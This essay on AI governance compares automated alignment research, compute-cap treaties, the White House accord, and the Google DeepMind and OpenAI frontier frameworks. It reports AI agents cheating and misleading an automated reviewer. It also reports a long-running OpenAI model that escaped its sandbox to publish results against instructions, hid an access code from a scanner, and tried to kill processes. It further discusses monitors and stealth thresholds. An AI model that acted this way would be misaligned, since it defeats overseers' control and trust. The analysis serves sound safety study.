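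The researchers detected cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score. Others imitated the format of a test in their training data or tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved their code. None of the methods in the final results came from a detected cheat. However, the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, reviewed the code and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating. If a future model had a hidden goal, its copies might share that goal and be unwilling to report one another.

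In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to help align a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best data closed 65% of the safety gap with only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

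This is close to what OpenAI had in mind in 2023, but on a small scale. The two models scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two-point difference is smaller than the uncertainty in such scores and equals about seven weeks of progress at 15 points a year. The early version of Opus had already received some training relevant to alignment. Sonnet also improved its data using the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score. The audit covered only the ten known failures, so a developer could not conclude from the 65% that the model was nearly as well aligned as the released one in other respects.

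### Questions without a benchmark

Anthropic's researchers chose these failures partly because computers could score the results. They cite a 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers may be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people's flawed judgment can miss errors. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such tasks, such as finding out what a model knows when it has a reason to hide it.

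Their study also shows that good measurements mattered. When agents worked on a single test, their improvements did not carry over to other tests, which the researchers could discover because they had a separate test for comparison. They therefore needed several tests for each failure. If nobody knows even one way to measure a problem, an agent may find a convincing answer that works only in the cases people happened to check.

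A developer might ask an automated researcher whether a new model would remain safe if it gained enough power to resist correction. No one can give the model that power just to find out. The researcher could offer experiments on weaker models and a long argument that the results apply to the new one, but people would have to judge whether the argument was sound. An agent that was excellent at raising test scores would not necessarily be any better at making sound arguments of this kind, and it might have learned to write arguments that people like.

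Some failures are measurable but slow to appear. The agents could test a method in about half an hour, but a model might misbehave only after several days of independent work. If each test took five days, five agents working in parallel would need 150 days to try 150 methods. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, because developers can often get quicker feedback on capabilities. They suggest training AI to predict which experiments are worth running, and to predict new kinds of failure from those seen in earlier models.

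Developers can test some of the harder skills indirectly. As in the third step of OpenAI's 2023 plan, they could give automated researchers models with problems that only the developers know about. They could also ask the AI questions that experts have settled through months of unpublished work, then have less expert reviewers judge its answers without seeing the experts' conclusions. If the reviewers often accepted wrong answers, developers would have good reason not to rely on similar reviews when the right answer was unknown.

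Good results would be encouraging, but they would come from questions that people had already answered. The first commenter on Bowman's essay wanted AI that would make a real effort on questions whose answers nobody could check, and that was good enough at philosophy to handle them. A developer can test for that effort by secretly mixing in questions with known answers. This works only while the AI can't identify those questions, and an AI that is very capable at alignment research might be unusually good at spotting them.

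## Plans that set a level not to be crossed

Anthony Aguirre, a physics professor, doesn't believe that a chain of AI systems, each aligning the next, can work. In the March 2025 edition of *Keep the Future Human*, he imagines a fern that gets a first-grader to look after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but the company will not end up serving the fern. The analogy leaves out checks along the way, and developers of automated researchers are counting on such checks. Rather than take the risk, Aguirre wants governments to stop companies from building such powerful systems.

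Plans that use a level of general capability as a limit need something an inspector can check. This is usually the amount of computation used to train a system rather than the system's ability.

### A prohibition without a measure

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, has no such measure. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supports building it. The accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is a much higher level than Exceptional AGI, so a company could build an Exceptional AGI without breaking the prohibition.

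The early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By late July 2026 the petition had 71,390 signatures. The Future of Life Institute wanted to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. A short text helps because people who disagree about enforcement can still sign it.

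A government that adopted the text as law would have to settle those disagreements. Suppose 80% of AI researchers in a survey thought superintelligence would be safe. The government would have to decide whether 80% was a broad consensus and whose opinions counted. The researchers would also be judging a system that nobody had built, so their evidence would have to come from theory and weaker systems. But the prohibition stays in place while experts are unsure, so developers would have to make the case for lifting it.

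### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre sets his limit at systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant might be general and autonomous without being especially intelligent, and a highly intelligent general system might only answer questions. He considers each of these much easier to control than a system with all three, which could replace people entirely.

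A developer could therefore stay on the permitted side of the line by giving a very capable system little freedom to act. But someone could add that freedom later by connecting the system to tools. Aguirre partly allows for this, because a developer who relied on low autonomy would have to show that autonomy was missing or guaranteed to be manageable.

Aguirre doesn't expect everyone to agree on whether a particular system is an AGI, so he would discourage AGI mainly through liability. A company that built a system with all three properties would be liable for any harm the system caused, even if the company had taken reasonable care. In some cases its leaders could face criminal charges. Companies whose systems lacked one of the properties would face only ordinary liability for negligence. Aguirre hopes that companies would then choose not to build full AGI until they could make it safe.

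Governments could introduce liability faster than a full system of regulation, but a court can award damages only after something has gone wrong. Damages would be of little use if people had permanently lost control of AI. Aguirre therefore also wants judges to be able to order a halt to clearly dangerous work.

Aguirre wants firmer limits for superintelligence. One would cap the total computation used to train a model, and another would cap how fast the finished system can run. The second cap matters because speed is an advantage. He estimates that 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second are enough for a model like those of 2024 to process text at human speed. With 100 times as much computing power, the model could work 100 times as fast.

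Governments could enforce these caps partly through the chips. Each chip would carry a secret key for signing messages. A regulator could make the chip stop working unless it regularly received a new licence, or allow it to connect only to certain other chips. The regulator could also check the chip's location by timing its replies. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away.

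### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The paper defines superintelligence as AI with such superhuman cognitive ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

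No inspector could safely test for that. The draft therefore includes a legal presumption that anyone who develops AI without authorization and beyond the treaty's limits is trying to create superintelligence. An inspector then only has to check whether a training run was too large or lacked approval. The limits are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

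| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | More than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training between the lower and upper limits | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Small training runs | Less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent | Only in declared facilities that inspectors monitor |

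Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability directly. They chose to limit computation instead because they want to stop a dangerous model from existing, and nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. The United States and the Soviet Union used a similar proxy in 1974, when they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which made it harder to develop larger warheads.

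The treaty's limits on chips and training are meant to work together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, they could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. A small group could therefore reach the lower limit in secret, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.

The upper limit is far below superintelligence. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low to stop development before AI can automate AI research, which might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years.

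### Why a cap has to fall

A fixed cap on training computation becomes weaker as researchers find better training methods. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier or 9 × 10^24 FLOP two years earlier.

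To keep the same meaning, the cap has to fall at the same rate. If the annual factor is g, the cap after t years should be:

cap = 10^24 / g^t

The table applies this to three estimates of g. *Keep the Future Human* cites a factor of 2.5, which comes from image recognition. Epoch AI later estimated a factor of about six for AI in general.

| Years after the cap is set | g = 2.5 | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
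| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

If the cap fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach 10^22 FLOP after a little over four years. Sixteen H100s could then reach the cap in a week instead of two years, so inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters. At a factor of six, this would happen in just over two and a half years. Eventually even home computers would be powerful enough to exceed the cap. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

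Progress can also come in bursts. According to the same 2024 estimate, the transformer design alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would require lowering the cap to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP at once, possibly with little warning.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. They dislike restricting research but think the cap would fail otherwise. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work, so governments could check on it through interviews and whistleblowers.

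If some progress continued anyway, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the cap immediately. The change would expire after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. This is a serious weakness, because either country could restore the looser cap by withholding approval, and the country making the fastest progress would have the most to gain from doing so.

The cap of 10^24 FLOP already allows more capable models than it did when Scher and colleagues proposed it in November 2025. If training efficiency triples in a year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in November 2026 would be about as capable as one that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP in November 2025, which is the scale of DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues left a margin for such improvements, but governments would need to recalculate the cap before adopting the treaty.

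### Objections and replies

Training computation is an imperfect proxy for a system's capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so Aguirre calls a cap on computation "a somewhat blunt tool". He accepts that the cap would probably have to be quite low to prevent an AGI capable of serious disruption.

A training cap also misses improvements that need no training. Different software alone sharply raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, and reasoning models do better when they compute for longer. Aguirre's limit on running speed would help with this. The treaty concentrates on training, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge may become inadequate. If a model could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people used it, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

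In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably not that capable. That is harder to assume now that OpenAI says it has an AI research intern, even one that still needs human direction. By the time a government has clear proof that AI can automate research, it may be too late to rely on a training cap.

A model below the cap could still be dangerous in one domain, such as cyberattack. The draft treaty lets the technical body pause an approved training run if the model shows worrying abilities, so inspectors would still need tests for specific dangers. But no one would monitor runs below 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept that risk partly because models of that size had so far appeared harmless. Their main concern is losing control to AI, which they consider less survivable than misuse.

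A low cap would also prevent some useful and harmless systems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and would allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. They argue that the cap should still be low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting it too high could be an irreversible mistake.

Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that if a company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might end up controlling it, which would concentrate power far more. This is a reason to accept some surveillance, but it doesn't show that a particular government would use surveillance responsibly. To limit abuse, Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries.

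No country can solve the problem alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China might gain a couple of years if they did not enforce it elsewhere. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet and propose starting with measures to build trust between countries.

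They also expect the halt to last a long time, potentially decades. Their suggested conditions for ending it are more specific than the petition's. Alignment researchers would need a record of success over several years, and experts would have to agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under international monitoring.

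This is where the treaty conflicts most directly with plans for automated alignment research, because its limits are meant to prevent the systems that could do most of that research. People would have to make progress more slowly with weaker tools. Scher and colleagues think the delay is justified. They accept that automated research might work if developers were far more cautious, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble because early AGIs may be misaligned or unable to solve the problem quickly enough.

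### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord concerns how companies check their models and does not limit how capable the models may become. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it is one page long and voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

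The companies agreed to four layers of checks. They will monitor models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and try to prevent models from hacking into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check them again. An independent committee of the board will receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after very different tests.

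An executive order that Trump signed the same day tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. A law that banned super intelligence in this sense would ban all AI, including modest systems. The order gave the president's science adviser until late November 2026 to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could adopt.

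If a company tried to train a model with 10^27 FLOP, 1,000 times the limit in the draft treaty, inspectors would stop the run regardless of what the model could do or how well the company would control it. Under the accord, an auditor would check whether the company's controls were working, whatever the size of the run. The auditor could therefore catch a poorly monitored model well below the treaty's cap. But the accord sets no point at which a company must stop, even if its models keep getting more capable and nobody knows how to control the next one.

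The accord may still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter note that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. In a negligence case, for example, a court might ask why an AI developer had no outside auditor. But under the stricter liability that Aguirre proposes for the most dangerous systems, having an auditor would not be a defence.

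In October 2026 Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group has 120 days to deliver a report on AI risks, including standards for advanced models. Its charter reportedly proposes considering whether to legally require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Some Democrats in Congress have objected that a task force cannot replace enforceable safeguards.

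## Connecting a level-based plan to risk thresholds

Google DeepMind has a safety plan built around a level of general capability and a separate policy built around risk thresholds. In the plan, Shah and colleagues describe safeguards for a future Exceptional AGI. The Frontier Safety Framework, which is the policy, sets out when a particular Gemini model needs safeguards and what the company must establish before releasing it.

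The two documents depend on each other. Shah and colleagues rely on the framework to define which capabilities make misuse dangerous and when a model has them. The framework gives only a few examples of safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, and refers readers to the plan's chapters on misuse and misalignment for more. The framework never mentions Exceptional AGI, so a Gemini model could reach that level without the company taking on any new duty, unless the model also crossed one of the framework's thresholds.

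### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google published the first version of the framework in May 2024 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Most of the framework's thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe.

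| Threshold | Type | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Tracked | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | No fixed level |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Critical | Help the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
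| Cyberattack | Critical | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Critical | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | Evade basic oversight well enough that it might seriously undermine human control | No fixed level |
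| Acceleration of AI research | Critical | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| Automation of AI research | Critical | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, a research organisation, for protecting a model's weights. Someone who stole the weights could strip out the safeguards. Google added level 2+, which is RAND's second level plus measures against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. Google accepts that states might want to steal a model that was very good at hacking, but it doesn't recommend a higher level for cyber because it expects automated defences to help and thinks stricter security would slow innovation too much.

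Before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company, it tests how close the model is to each threshold. If the model is at a critical level, staff must write a safety case. If it is at a tracked level, a less demanding assessment of the remaining risk is enough. In both cases, someone with authority inside Google has to accept the remaining risk before the release.

Google can take its competitors into account when it makes this decision. If another company has already released a similar model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own model adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, since an attacker would use the less protected model instead. But if every company reasoned this way, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them.

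### Misalignment as a threshold

Shah and Farquhar say that Google became the first company to include misalignment in such a framework when it published version 2 in February 2025. Version 3.1 combines misalignment with AI research and gives it the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Stealth here means the model's ability to get around basic oversight. Situational awareness means its ability to discover and use details of the setting it runs in, such as whether anyone records its commands.

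A model reaches this level when Google can no longer rule out that these abilities would let it significantly undermine human control. At roughly that point, the company could no longer make the broad inability argument. Google then has to reassess the risk periodically, including the risk from its own employees' use of the model. It may have to add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

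The company can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the relevant harmful tendencies. This judgement is a weaker basis for a decision because it relies on behavioural tests, which a model with enough situational awareness might recognise.

Google has already come close to using this part of the framework. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's summary of its assessment of that model, released in autumn 2026. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the tracked level for stealth and the critical levels for cyberattack and biological information. Mowshowitz noted that all the leading developers increasingly run many tests and make an overall judgement. He thought their practical decisions had been reasonable so far, but that the method would fail at a company that only wanted to look safe.

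### How the plan and the thresholds differ

The Exceptional level compares an AI system with skilled adults, while the misuse thresholds measure how much more harm people could do with the model than without any generative AI. A model that is worse at chemistry than most professional chemists might still explain a dangerous procedure clearly enough for a beginner to follow. The stealth threshold is closer to the plan's concerns because it compares the model's abilities with the oversight it faces.

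Nothing in the plan happens automatically when a model reaches Level 4, whereas a test result under the framework can delay a release. For misuse, Google must show that its safeguards work before it releases a model to outsiders, but not before it uses the model internally. For AI research and misalignment, it must also show this before high-risk internal uses, such as having the model build security systems. Neither rule requires those safeguards for further development of the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is stricter at its highest tier. It requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches a Critical threshold, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

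The plan helps researchers choose projects but doesn't assign anyone a decision. The framework assigns decisions to an "appropriate governance function" without naming the people involved. Some of the evidence for those decisions comes from specialists who assess Gemini's risks. According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, 90 specialists who do this work were due to move in September 2026 from DeepMind to the Google division that handles public policy and government relations. The move might make them more independent of the people who build Gemini. But it would also separate them from the researchers who develop many of the safeguards, and their new division has an interest in how Google's risks look to governments.

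Preparation can start late under the framework, since the alert thresholds are only slightly below the critical levels. Google may also wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing safeguards. But Shah and Farquhar say the framework has sometimes helped Google start on safeguards well before it needed them. They found the early start especially useful for probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal activity. Installing probes meant changing many parts of the software that runs Gemini.

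Work on amplified oversight has to start much earlier. DeepMind's researchers have published studies of debate for years without being able to show that it works reliably on superhuman systems. If they had waited for a model to cross an alert threshold, they would have had perhaps one round of testing to invent the method. The main practical advantage of planning around a general level is that it gives researchers a reason to begin before any test can produce a worrying result.

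### Thresholds for AI research

The thresholds for AI research come closest to a general capability level, because research requires many skills, from programming and statistics to judging which ideas are worth pursuing. The danger is also general, since an AI that speeds up AI research could cause every other threshold to be reached sooner. In 2024, METR listed automated AI research among the threats covered by the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

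Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold applies to a model that people have used to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The automation threshold applies to a model that can "fully automate the work" of any Google team trying to make AI more capable, at a comparable total cost. Google recommends its highest security level for such a model because a thief with enough computers could use it to develop far more powerful AI quickly.

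An Exceptional AGI might not meet the automation definition. It only has to reach the 99th percentile on most tasks, so it could lack a skill that a research team needs. It might also cost too much, since Shah expects the first automated researchers to be expensive. A system that cost three times as much as the team it replaced would not meet the definition, though a company in a race might gladly pay for it.

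Other companies have chosen different comparisons. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the High tier for self-improvement when, compared with a 2024 baseline, it helps about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical tier requires either a superhuman research scientist or progress fast enough, for several months, to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a lower threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher and a higher one at dramatically accelerating the scaling of AI.

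A model could therefore cross Anthropic's 2025 threshold for an entry-level researcher and still be far from replacing Google's best team. It is also unclear how these tiers relate to OpenAI's research intern. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built one, but did not say which self-improvement tier, if any, the system had reached. An assistant that can complete some tasks lasting several days sounds fairly close to a mid-career engineer, but OpenAI's agents still needed a lot of human steering on longer tasks.

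Google may use evidence about its own research speed to assess these thresholds, since it doesn't expect outsiders to put more effort into AI research than it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved.

Automating one part of a project can have a surprisingly small effect on the whole. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. Coding then takes 4% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%, so the project takes 64% as long, which makes research about 1.6 times as fast. Google's framework doesn't specify whether an increase of that size would count as "substantially accelerating", or which years provide the historical rate.

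This vagueness soon mattered, in November 2026, when DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI models were helping to improve their successors and that this was driving the recent leap in Google's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He also said that people would continue to oversee the process. His remarks don't necessarily contradict the October report, since AI could be responsible for much of the latest progress without making progress faster than before. But outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is close unless Google publishes its measure of acceleration.

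A model also reaches the acceleration threshold only after AI progress has sped up, when developers have less time to prepare. An alert threshold can help if someone sets it early enough. The planning level helps in another way, because Shah and colleagues assume that faster research is plausible and look for safeguards that can be ready in time.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that a risk threshold can trigger safety measures without any agreement about general capability. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical tier for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

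OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), so the restrictions began more than three weeks before it was confident that Astra met the threshold. Waiting for confirmation would have left employees using a possibly dangerous model under the old rules.

A model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws on its own, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on protected targets when given a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that started when a browser opened a file. The attack broke out of the browser's sandbox, the isolated area meant to contain harmful code, and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

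OpenAI had to guard against both malicious users and Astra itself. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for cyberattack help, compared with 59% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had the remaining 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore uses refusals as only one of its safeguards, along with automated detectors and monitoring for suspicious accounts.

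To assess the danger from Astra itself, OpenAI drew on an incident in July, when some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI built a simulation in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI designed the test around a known incident, so Astra might still misbehave in a different kind of situation.

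OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its internal monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

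OpenAI did not pause all its research. In the reinforcement learning work it analysed, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August, but a 17.2% rise in the number allocated to other models made up for about 85% of that fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the total. The table shows this for every 100 chips in use before the restrictions.

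| Models | Before 7 August | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | about 25 | about 10 |
| All others | about 75 | about 87 |
| Total | 100 | about 98 |

The threshold therefore slowed work on one class of models without reducing total work much. OpenAI may have wanted this if the other models were safer to train. But a threshold tied to one model's hacking ability does not limit how quickly the company's other models improve, and one of them could later gain the same ability.

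The threshold was also only one reason for the slowdown. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It took these steps in response to an actual failure, before it knew that Astra might be Critical.

OpenAI made these decisions while people still disagreed about whether any system counted as AGI. The company did not need to settle that question to decide that a model able to break into well-protected computers required better security.

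### Failures in a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that the company built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When employees began using it on a limited scale, it behaved in problematic ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered.

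In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a useful new method. It had been instructed to post the results only on Slack, the company's chat service, but under the contest's rules, entrants had to submit their work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules instead. It spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox and then published the method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used the idea.

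In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access code. The model split the code into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran, so the complete code was never visible to the scanner. It told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that examined the whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of these cases, the model had tried to shut down every process it had permission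 to stop, but the command timed out.

A threshold for severe cyber harm would probably not have identified this model as dangerous, because escaping one sandbox is much easier than attacking many well-protected systems. A test for stealth might have done better, since the model could evade a scanner. But OpenAI also needed to know whether the model would do this without being asked. Shah has pointed out that a model's tendencies can change from one version to the next even when its abilities improve gradually.

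If OpenAI had planned for an Exceptional AGI, it would have had some of the right safeguards, because Shah and colleagues propose restricting and monitoring a model as if it were an untrusted insider. A company that had prepared for a highly capable insider would have been less likely to rely on a monitor that looked at actions one by one.

However, OpenAI could not have worked out where to look from the general level alone. Earlier models gave up when they met the limits of the sandbox, while this one kept trying. Level 4 doesn't specify how persistent a model is or how long it can work. An equally capable model limited to ten minutes of work could not have spent an hour searching for a way out. Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale for a similar reason.

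Part of the problem came from a weakness in the models, as OpenAI found that they became worse at remembering instructions as tasks got longer. Someone who pictured a system in the top 1% of skilled adults might not have thought to test whether it could remember where to post its results. OpenAI needed to ask how long the model would work without supervision and what it could do in that time, which it could have asked at any level of general capability.

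### General scores as a screen

A general capability score can still help a company decide which models to test for particular dangers. Thorough testing requires experts and time, and developers produce many versions of each model. Under Google's framework, staff look at a new version's size, origin and performance on general benchmarks after each round of later training. If it seems much more capable than the last version they assessed, they consider whether it needs another full assessment.

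Shah and Farquhar report that the Epoch Capabilities Index also helps them identify which models are most important to assess. The framework uses a general comparison even earlier, in defining a frontier model partly by whether its general capabilities approach or exceed those of Google's other models.

This kind of screen can miss a model with one unusual strength. Suppose a developer trains a new version mainly on hacking and its score on the index rises by two points. That increase is within the index's usual uncertainty of about three points, but the version might now cross the cyber threshold. Google can reduce this risk by also running shorter tests for specific dangers. A low cutoff for the screen makes sense because a false alarm leads to an extra round of testing, while a miss could lead the company to release a dangerous model.

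In its 2024 AGI Readiness Policy, Magic, a start-up that develops AI for programming, used a coding score to decide when it needed detailed thresholds. If one of its models scored more than 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public coding test, the company would add a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities before substantial further development. This meant a small company didn't have to hire biosecurity experts while its models were still weak. But coding skill is an uncertain guide to other dangers, and a model could become useful for biological weapons before its coding score passed 50%.

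The European Union's AI Act applies extra rules to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the upper limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Such a model is still legal, but its developer must evaluate it, reduce any serious risks to society, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers.

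The European standard refers to the most advanced models, so it rises as AI improves. This keeps attention on the systems whose risks are least familiar. However, a model that helps people make weapons doesn't become less dangerous when a better model appears, so regulators can't rely only on a comparison with the most advanced models to decide which older models still need safeguards.

OpenAI adopted a similar rule for its own research in 2026. It requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule defines a level of general capability by comparison with another AI system instead of people, and the monitoring requirement applies immediately. OpenAI did not specify how it would decide whether a model was as capable as Sol. But it does not depend on that judgement for hacking, because it applies its strictest security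 rules to Astra and to specialised cyber models. A weaker general model that was unusually good at cyberattacks would therefore still face those rules.

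## What a single level hides

Two AI systems can have the same general score but pose very different dangers. Suppose a developer tests two systems in five domains, scores each domain from 0 to 100, and requires extra safeguards for any system that scores at least 90 in cyberattack. The scores below are invented.

| Domain | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 60 | 95 |
| Programming | 60 | 95 |
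| Biology | 60 | 50 |
| Planning | 60 | 30 |
| Persuasion | 60 | 30 |
| Average | 60 | 60 |

Both systems average 60, but only System B crosses the cyber threshold.

Morris and colleagues' ladder rates a system by the standard it reaches on most tasks rather than by its average, but it has the same problem. If the scores are percentiles of skilled adults and every domain counts equally, System A reaches the 60th percentile everywhere and System B reaches at least the 50th in three domains out of five, so both are Competent. If "most" meant four domains out of five, System B would drop to Emerging, below System A, even though System B is the one that needed the cyber safeguards.

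System A could still be more dangerous than System B when acting alone. Suppose an AI needs at least 55 in cyberattack, planning and persuasion to escape from a poorly protected company. System A meets all three thresholds. System B is a better hacker but can't plan, though a criminal using it could do the planning. One very strong ability may therefore be enough for misuse, because the user can supply the rest. An AI acting alone needs every ability that its plan requires, so its weakest one matters most. An average doesn't show how strong the best ability is or how weak the worst one is.

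### Profiles of real systems

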